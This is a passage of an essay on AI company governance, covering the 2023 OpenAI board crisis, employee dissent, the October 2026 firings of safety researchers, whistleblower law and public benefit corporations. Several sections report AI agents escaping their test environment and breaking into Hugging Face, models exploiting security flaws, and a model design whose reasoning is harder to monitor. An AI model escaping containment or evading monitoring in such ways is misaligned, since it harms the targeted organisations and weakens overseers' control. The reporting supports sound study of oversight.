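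Much of what the directors had left unexplained came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In recorded testimony, McCauley said the directors had not been confident that they "were informed and could make informed decisions", Courthouse News reported. She said OpenAI's mission made this more worrying because the stakes were going to rise. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, and that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says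 Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

Altman denied trying to deceive anybody. California Insider reported that he testified he had returned because he "cared about the mission and the people" and because he thought it was the last chance to have a laboratory with OpenAI's mission and structure.

This testimony makes the dismissal look more like an attempt to protect the mission than it did at the time, because directors can't protect a mission if the chief executive misleads them. But none of these witnesses identified a specific dangerous plan that the dismissal was meant to stop, and some had reasons to judge Altman harshly. Murati and Sutskever had both left to start companies that compete with OpenAI.

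The evidence in Sutskever's 52-page memo was also weaker than its length suggests. He got most or all of the screenshots from Murati. He repeated stories about Altman and Brockman without checking them with Brockman, Kwon or the executive who had supposedly told one of them. He said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. The staff couldn't have known these details, but they were right to suspect that the board had prepared badly.

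### Protecting their shares

The staff also had a great deal of money at stake. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and employees were waiting for a sale that would let them cash out some of their shares. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and others who have been promised a large share of a company's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders but not from superstakeholders. It cites Altman's reinstatement by Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted from its commitments.

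If money decided who signed the letter, employees with the most shares should have signed first, and those with none should have been the least willing to sign. Nobody has published the signatures alongside the shareholdings, so outsiders can't check this.

The threat is consistent with this explanation, even though OpenAI's shares would have been worth very little if everyone had moved to Microsoft, because a shareholder can rationally risk her shares to protect their value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee has shares worth $1 million and expects them to keep 30% of their value if the staff do nothing. She thinks a threat to leave has an 80% chance of bringing Altman back and restoring the shares' full value, but that they will be worthless if it fails. On average, her shares would be worth $800,000 if the staff make the threat, compared with $300,000 if they do nothing.

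The three researchers who quit on the Friday are better evidence that money was not the main motive. They left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before anyone could know Altman would return. But there were only three, and as long-serving researchers they may already have been rich enough to risk quitting.

Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares. His lawyer told him not to say what they had been worth in 2023, but at the trial he valued his holdings at about $7 billion, CTech reported. A person with that much at stake might not fully know his own motives. Still, he had put the shares at risk by voting to dismiss Altman, even if he hadn't foreseen how the staff would react.

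The letter presented saving the company as a defence of the mission, so employees who signed it could also believe they were keeping their promise to put the Charter before their shares. The promise did not help anyone tell whether an employee signed for the Charter or for her shares, since both gave her a reason to.

### Following colleagues and a leader

Employees may also have signed because their colleagues were signing, or because they trusted Altman. Many posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." The Guardian reported that one researcher wrote there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman returned. His warning was about what would happen to the company, and would have been just as true if Altman had deserved to be dismissed.

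A job at OpenAI was worth much less if everybody else left, and a small model shows how this could produce almost unanimous support. Suppose a job there is worth 100 to an employee if all her colleagues stay, and loses value in proportion to the number who go. If a fraction *x* of them leave, staying is worth

*100·(1 − x)*

Suppose an employee's only alternative is a job elsewhere without her colleagues, worth 20 to her, and she will leave only if she expects more than 80% of them to go. If Microsoft then offers to hire everyone, and a job there with Altman and her old team is worth 70, she will leave if she expects more than 30% to go. These numbers are invented, but with other numbers the offer would still lower the share of colleagues she must expect to leave before she would leave too. By the time 500 of the 770 employees had signed, or about 65%, even someone with no opinion about Altman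 or the mission had a good reason to add her name.

If this is what happened, people should have signed quickly, including some who distrusted Altman. They did sign quickly, though any popular petition might spread as fast. The signatures of Murati and Sutskever are stronger evidence. They had supplied most of the case against Altman and still criticised him under oath in 2026, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. Sutskever said he had feared the company "would be destroyed" otherwise. A wish to keep the company together can explain why they both signed, but trust in Altman can't.

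About 23 employees did not sign, and the news reports don't name them. If most were safety researchers, that would suggest some of the people who thought hardest about the risks sided with the board. If most were recent recruits without shares, that would suggest money was a more important reason for signing. Some may have been on holiday. Even if all 23 worked on safety, they might not have been typical of the safety staff. If OpenAI had employed 100 safety researchers, for example, at least 77 would have signed.

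Most employees had all of these reasons at once, so the number of signatures can't show which mattered most. The best evidence, from Murati and Sutskever, suggests that at least some people signed to save the company despite their doubts about its leader. They may have wanted to save it for the sake of the mission, their colleagues or their shares.

### What the jury decided

Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the non-profit's work into a commercial business. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyers used McCauley's testimony to argue that Altman had kept the board from pursuing the mission, and that his return had weakened it further.

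On 18 May, after less than two hours of discussion, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, the Associated Press (2026) reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to Fortune (2026).

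OpenAI won Elon Musk's lawsuit without the jury ruling on whether it had abandoned its original structure and purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury also didn't need to decide whether Microsoft had helped. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI was faithful to its mission. It also doesn't settle whether the old board or the staff was right in November 2023, because the jury wasn't choosing between them. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

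### The power to leave together

The directors could cite the mission as their reason for dismissing Altman, and the staff could cite it as their reason for wanting him back, both without misquoting it. To choose between them, someone would have needed to know how badly Altman had misled the board and what would happen to AI development if OpenAI collapsed, neither of which could be learned from the mission.

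The directors had the legal right to decide, and no court overruled them, but they gave way because otherwise they would soon have been running a company with almost no employees. This strongly supports one part of the immune-system argument, that staff can act together and force leaders to yield. It supports the idea that staff can recognise harm much more weakly, because almost everyone who signed the letter had not seen the evidence.

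The staff's power also came partly from Microsoft, which wanted to hire them because they were good at building AI. Employees who refused to build a profitable but dangerous model would have much more trouble finding a rich company willing to hire all 700 of them. Anthropic has hired worried researchers from OpenAI, but only a few at a time. A threat to leave together is therefore more likely to work for staff who want development to continue than for staff who want it to stop.

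Fried and Reiter emphasise how badly the attempt to remove Altman went for the board. The directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, yet Altman stayed, while most of the directors and eventually several of the company's most safety-minded researchers left. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by people with money at risk would have caused such a crisis. They may be right, but such directors might also have tolerated a chief executive who misled them, as long as the company kept growing.

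Supporters of the immune-system argument can reasonably reply that the staff never had a chance to apply the mission to the facts, because the directors kept the facts to themselves. If the board had shown employees its evidence on the Friday, those who cared about safe AI might have accepted the dismissal. On this view, an inexperienced board mishandled one dismissal, and a better-prepared board could still rely on its staff's belief in the mission.

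Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence and signed anyway, which counts against this reply. But they signed on the Monday, when they were choosing between OpenAI under Altman and perhaps no OpenAI. On the Friday, Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job, and the same evidence might have persuaded many more people to wait. The directors would still have had to persuade a lot of them, because in the invented example, once Microsoft made its offer, an employee would stay only if she expected at least 70% of her colleagues to stay too. The board would have had one weekend to convince them, using screenshots that Sutskever had not checked.

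## Employees who object, organise or resign

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced their leaders to back down, but they were trying to keep a chief executive and had another employer ready to hire them. The immune-system argument depends on a harder case, in which employees object to something their own executives want to do. An employee has to see the danger, report it to somebody who can stop it and find colleagues who will support her, and the leaders then have to change course.

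### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes a person slower to leave and therefore more likely to speak up first.

Hirschman started from the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient for years although lorries competed with it for freight. He concluded that this competition, which most economists would have expected to improve the railway, had made it worse because the customers who minded most about the poor service switched to lorries and stopped complaining. The railway could ignore the lost business because the state covered its losses.

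A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company is in much the same position as those customers. She is one of the people most likely to object, and the company's sales don't fall when she leaves. Between the 2023 revolt and mid-May 2024, OpenAI lost several such people, including Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe. As Transformer pointed out, none of the four appears to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, which would put them among the roughly 23 employees who didn't.

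An employee's objections can also carry more weight if she can threaten to resign. Hirschman thought managers listen more carefully to someone who could leave, provided that they would miss her and that she is loyal enough to complain rather than leave at the first disappointment.

Hirschman's theory also suggests why worried employees may stay too long. Unlike a customer who gets rid of a bad car, a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives with the effects of its products. She may decide that the worse the company behaves, the more it needs her inside. Hirschman saw this among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and kept their jobs. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, heard them out and discounted what they said because it was so predictable.

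### Warnings that went only to executives

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and they added no security measures.

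In line with the immune-system argument, these employees noticed a danger, described it accurately and told people who could have acted. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, based its account on messages it saw and on employees it didn't name. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but accepted that it needed to "move faster" on security.

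*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI also missed or failed to act on evidence that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed the events through new monitoring software in October, the software flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. If it had been running then, executives would have had time to stop the test, but they had already put the release date ahead of a written warning and could have put it ahead of an alarm too.

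Employees told The New York Times that colleagues had asked about similar problems for months and that managers had dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. As far as the reporting shows, these colleagues asked separately and in private, so executives never had to face them all at once. Outside security researchers had a similar experience. When the firm Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" the firm had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

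### Objecting together

Google's staff had more success in 2018 by objecting together and in public. Google was supplying the US Department of Defense with AI to analyse drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

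The signatories made up less than 5% of Google's 85,000 or so employees, but they ended Google's part in the project and won a pledge about weapons. Objectors therefore don't need anything like the 97% who signed at OpenAI in 2023. These staff were asking Google to give up relatively little money, though. The contract was initially worth about $9 million, according to press reports, when Google's parent company earned more than $100 billion a year. Other contractors took over the work, and Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

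In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. It asked for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading AI companies, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (Mowshowitz). If she was right, the share of staff who signed was about twice that at Google.

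OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. They risked little by doing so, because Wang and the others were asking the US government to set the pace for everyone, and neither company had to slow down alone. The letter is good evidence that many AI employees are worried and can organise across companies. It doesn't show whether their leaders would yield to them in a disagreement, because the leaders agreed with the letter.

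Antitrust law was a practical reason to involve the government. When the chief executives later said they wanted to slow down, four AI chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If employees persuade their leaders to slow down together with rivals, the agreement may therefore conflict with antitrust law.

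In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

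Few companies would be comfortable with employees writing this about their products weeks before a share sale, so the posts are some of the best evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak frankly. They also suggest that speaking frankly may change little. Neither man was revealing a danger to Anthropic's leaders, who by Marks's account were at least as worried as he was. Both men stayed, presumably because they thought the danger would be greater without the company. They could become like Hirschman's official dissenters, whose predictable warnings nobody has to answer.

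### What the resignations changed

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Leike resigned the next month because, he wrote, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the total, and the company closed the team the same week he resigned. Eleven days after Leike's public criticism, OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee, though it may have been planning one already.

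Several people left OpenAI in 2026 over narrower disagreements. Zoë Hitzig resigned in February because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would tempt the company to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, left in March because she thought its agreement with the Pentagon had needed more deliberation about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI kept the agreement. David Robinson, who also left that year, has proposed safety practices for AI companies.

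Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't name a decision that Anthropic should reverse, so the company had nothing specific to answer.

Coxon's resignation had the most visible consequences. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff did not understand the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff did but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to do it. Five days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

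The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation at least hastened Amodei's essay. But Amodei was also responding to months of incidents in which AI agents had attacked real organisations, and more than a thousand AI employees had already asked for a slower pace. Coxon's resignation had some advantages over most of the others. He had worked on making models more capable, so nobody could dismiss him as a safety specialist defending his budget. He had also seen both companies from the inside, and he spoke when the public was already alarmed.

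OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak had indirectly helped to persuade Coxon to resign from Anthropic. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, examine its records, and made Korbak the main technical contact. Coxon described METR's report as "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, the chief executives of both companies had promised changes. This sequence of events is fairly close to what supporters of the immune-system argument hope for, except that it needed two companies, a non-profit and the press. About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed Korbak.

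### Agreements that silenced people who left

Employees who resign can warn the public only if they are free to say why they left. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million at stake, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Such an agreement leaves the public worse off than in Hirschman's railway example, because the people who care most have left and can't complain from outside either.

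Vox exposed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI power over former employees' vested shares. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns.

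OpenAI used these terms despite its Charter's promise about conflicts of interest, and many employees who believed in the Charter must have signed them when they left. The terms stayed hidden partly because they discouraged people from discussing them. Everyone who had recently left must have known about the practice, but it ended only after one person was willing to give up a fortune and a reporter wrote about it.

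### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, three researchers who worked on keeping AI systems under human control. All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

They were especially concerned about a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. These notes can show people what a model is planning, and investigators relied on them to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing anything, so it can do more of its reasoning without notes. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor, according to Understanding AI's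 *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told critics that the design differed only modestly from older models, but agreed that an industry race towards models nobody could monitor would be dangerous.

During the summer, Balesni and colleagues wrote a proposal for AI companies to rule out designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. He said he had removed company secrets from the version he shared. Greenblatt had written a similar proposal, and METR hired him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs.

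On 1 September, the news site The Information reported on Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked to see their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

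The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. The researchers say none of them received a written explanation.

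OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with one outside group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It later told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. It also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself a problem. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company found a "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details.

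Both accounts are plausible. Somebody did leak one of OpenAI's most closely guarded designs, and an employer looking for the source has reason to worry about employees whose private messages to an outsider have vanished. OpenAI also questioned other employees and is not known to have dismissed them, so the investigation probably wasn't just a way to remove these three. But it would be a striking coincidence if three of the company's best-known internal critics had each broken the rules badly enough to lose their jobs on the same day. The coincidence is harder to believe because they heard different reasons and there was nothing in writing.

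Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three researchers mishandled, who spoke to The Information, or what OpenAI meant by a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined" in the researchers' letter. They also don't know whether OpenAI applies its rule about messaging apps to everyone. The deleted messages might have settled part of the dispute. Their loss hurts the researchers as much as the company, since the messages could have cleared the researchers. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, asking among other things what the researchers had shared and with whom.

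The remaining employees can become more cautious without knowing whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers for their criticism. Understanding AI observed that OpenAI would be unlikely to admit it if it had, so the company's denial can't do much to reassure anyone. With invented figures, suppose an employee has $5 million in unvested shares and thinks it 80% likely that OpenAI is telling the truth. She also thinks that if OpenAI does punish critics, it will dismiss one in ten of them. Her expected loss from objecting is then 2% of her shares, or $100,000. She might accept that risk if she expected executives to act on her warning, but they didn't act on the warnings about test monitoring.

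The fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's leaders on 8 October that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors, as it had promised, to keep its models' reasoning readable and to say clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. The recipients included the Safety and Security Committee, created in 2024, and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, Financial Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Unnamed research leaders replied in public that they agreed about monitoring and auditors, and both sides could claim to be acting for the mission, as in 2023.

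Anthropic has since published a clearer rule, so its employees have less need to guess what they may say. It told them to share information with METR, which now has much the same access as Anthropic's own staff, except in a few categories that include model architectures. But the designs that worried Korbak and Balesni were architectures, so the rule would have kept METR from learning about them.

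OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise, because the assessors did not get the access an employee has. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, can't publish a claim an employee has made to it unless OpenAI confirms the claim or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This arrangement gives employees a new way to report a danger, but Wang said she worried that they would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

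### What the law protects

Employees almost anywhere in the United States have some legal protection when they report a crime, but much less when they report that a lawful project could be catastrophic. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York an exception.

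In 2025 California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, passed SB 53, a law that protects some AI company employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks when they report to state or federal authorities or to managers who can act. It may not cover an engineer in another department, or anyone who takes a concern to a journalist or a non-profit such as METR.

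To be protected, an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face would have needed good reason to believe that it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one software company might not have met that test. Balesni could argue that his proposal about hidden reasoning was a report of catastrophic risk, but he would then have to show that it contributed to his dismissal. If he succeeded, OpenAI would have to prove with strong evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, and explain its reasons to a court.

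The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law, and would stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

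Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher who believes Anthropic has misled investors about a dangerous model may therefore be better protected than one who believes the company is about to endanger the public but has disclosed the danger to investors.

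Even under a good law, retaliation would be difficult to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation. Legal protection can compensate an employee years later, but by then the executives will have long since made the decision she objected to.

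### When objection has worked

OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the safety of its models twice in 2026, with opposite results. In the months before the Hugging Face attack, executives rejected warnings about testing to keep releases on schedule. In September, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. The company's mission probably doesn't explain the difference, because it was the same both times and researchers are unlikely to have become more committed to it over the summer.

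By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked real organisations, the press was following every incident and members of Congress were asking for explanations. A second disaster would have hurt the company far more than the first. The researchers also had stronger evidence, because new safeguards had just failed to keep OpenAI's latest model off the internet. The publicity and the stronger evidence came at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Either way, staff succeeded only after the kind of harm that, according to the immune-system argument, they should prevent.

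Publicity has worked fastest when leaders could give way without losing much money. Google lost a contract that was tiny by its standards. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, so withdrawing its threat to do so reduced its power over former employees but involved very little money. Hitzig resigned over OpenAI's advertising and Kalinowski over its Pentagon agreement. Both resignations also drew plenty of publicity, but OpenAI kept the advertising and the agreement.

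Employees have also done better when they objected to a single thing that leaders could cancel, such as a contract or a clause in an agreement. Leike, by contrast, objected to many decisions about computing power and priorities, each of which a manager could defend. A company can become less safe through such decisions without there being a single plan for staff to oppose.

Scarce skills protect objectors less than the competition for AI researchers might suggest. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang during a safety crisis, even though they were prominent in a small field. It could still train and sell models without them. Employees have the most power when the company's next plans depend on their work, which is usually truer of people who build models than of people who test them. Even the builders may soon lose that power. AI agents at Anthropic already work several times as many hours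 as its staff, and if they take over more of the research, executives will have less reason to fear resignations.

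## How far the law binds the companies to their missions

Employees who object to a plan depend on their executives to listen, unless the law gives someone the power to overrule the executives. The immune-system argument therefore relies partly on the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written their missions into legal documents. How well these documents protect the public depends on who can enforce them and what a court or a vote could make the company do.

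### A motto that bound nobody

When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders put the motto "Don't be evil" in the prospectus and told investors they would give up some short-term gains to do good in the world. The words were not legally binding, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* points out, and critics have accused Google of abandoning them. In 2018 the company moved the motto, without needing anyone's permission, from the opening of its code of conduct to the last line.

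Google's founders protected their control of the company much more firmly than its motto, "Don't be evil." They and other insiders kept shares with ten votes each, while the public bought shares with one, so the insiders could outvote everyone else. Investors who thought Google had violated the motto could sell their shares but could not replace the people in charge. Quoting the motto in their 2018 letter against Project Maven helped staff embarrass executives, but the motto did not legally bind the company.

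Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation "a bigger deal" than Google's motto or OpenAI's non-profit foundation. The claim about the motto is right, because the directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal duty, whereas Google's had only a slogan. The claim about OpenAI's foundation is much more doubtful.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

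Delaware, where most large listed American companies are incorporated, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. An ordinary company's board has to act in the company's best interests. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a PBC's directors must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The company also has to set standards for pursuing that benefit and report on progress at least every two years.

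The law requires directors to balance three interests but doesn't say how much weight to give each. Anthropic told investors that the law protects its directors from liability if they make an informed, disinterested decision that considers all three. Suppose the safety team recommends delaying a launch by a month, and the directors read its memo, discuss it for an afternoon and launch anyway. A judge would ask whether they had informed themselves and whether any of them had a personal stake in the decision. If they were informed and had no such stake, the Delaware statute would let the judge reject their decision only if no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Directors therefore have to consider the mission, but they will rarely lose a case for deciding against it.

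The same leniency gives a board considerable freedom to put the mission first if it wants to, though it gives indifferent directors little reason to do so. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. The directors would have had to sell even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, because he was offering far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. A PBC's directors could have taken such doubts into account. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a PBC up for sale doesn't have to get the highest reasonable price for its shares.

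Only shareholders can sue a PBC's board for neglecting its public benefit, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. At Anthropic's valuation, 2% would be worth about $30 billion. But at the offer price of $83, 24,097 shares are enough to reach $2 million, and several investors can combine their holdings. Many Anthropic employees will pass that threshold by themselves once they own their shares outright, which gives them a legal power that staff elsewhere seldom have. But an employee who used it would be suing her employer, and possibly lowering the value of her shares, over a decision that judges will hardly review. She would also have very few earlier cases to guide her. Etsy, the online marketplace, gave this uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC.

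People outside the company can't sue over its mission, because the statute gives directors no duty to the members of the public who would benefit from the mission. If an AI system damaged a town's water supply, the residents could claim compensation under ordinary law, but they could not sue Anthropic for failing to benefit humanity. Legislators had a sensible reason for this limit, since competitors and campaigners would otherwise bring cases constantly and judges would have to set AI policy. But it means the public must rely on the company's investors to enforce the mission.

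### How OpenAI's charity kept control

OpenAI's 2019 terms were stricter than a public benefit corporation's, because they ranked the mission above investors' returns instead of asking directors to balance the two. They also capped returns, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. But the non-profit's directors were responsible for enforcing the mission's priority, and when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, they had to take him back within five days.

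In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the business into a PBC in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer have control. Musk was already suing the company. In April 2025, former employees, legal scholars and Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, in an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that the non-profit needed control of the company to keep AGI safe and that no amount of money could replace that control.

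The two attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI's parent is a charity, registered in Delaware and based in California. A state's attorney general can sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, and doesn't need to own shares in its business. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

They settled the terms that October. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The terms also removed the cap on investors' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block a model's release even if OpenAI's own safety rules would allow it. The company must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making major changes to its governance.

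OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its board to consider only the mission, and not the interests of shareholders, on matters of safety and security, CNA reported. An ordinary PBC's duty doesn't specify how much weight directors must give profit, but for these decisions the certificate sets that weight at zero. Someone still has to decide which matters count as safety and security. If OpenAI wants to release a model before a competitor does, the sales team may see the decision as one about timing, while the safety team sees it as one about risk. Even when everyone agrees that a matter concerns safety, the directors have to decide what the mission requires, and they could conclude that humanity needs the model soon.

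The Foundation is also less separate from the company than the terms suggest. When the new structure took effect, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. A director who had approved a launch for the company would have to review her own decision for the Foundation. The terms required OpenAI to appoint at least two Foundation directors within a year who were not on the company's board. This helps, but the other directors could still outvote two.

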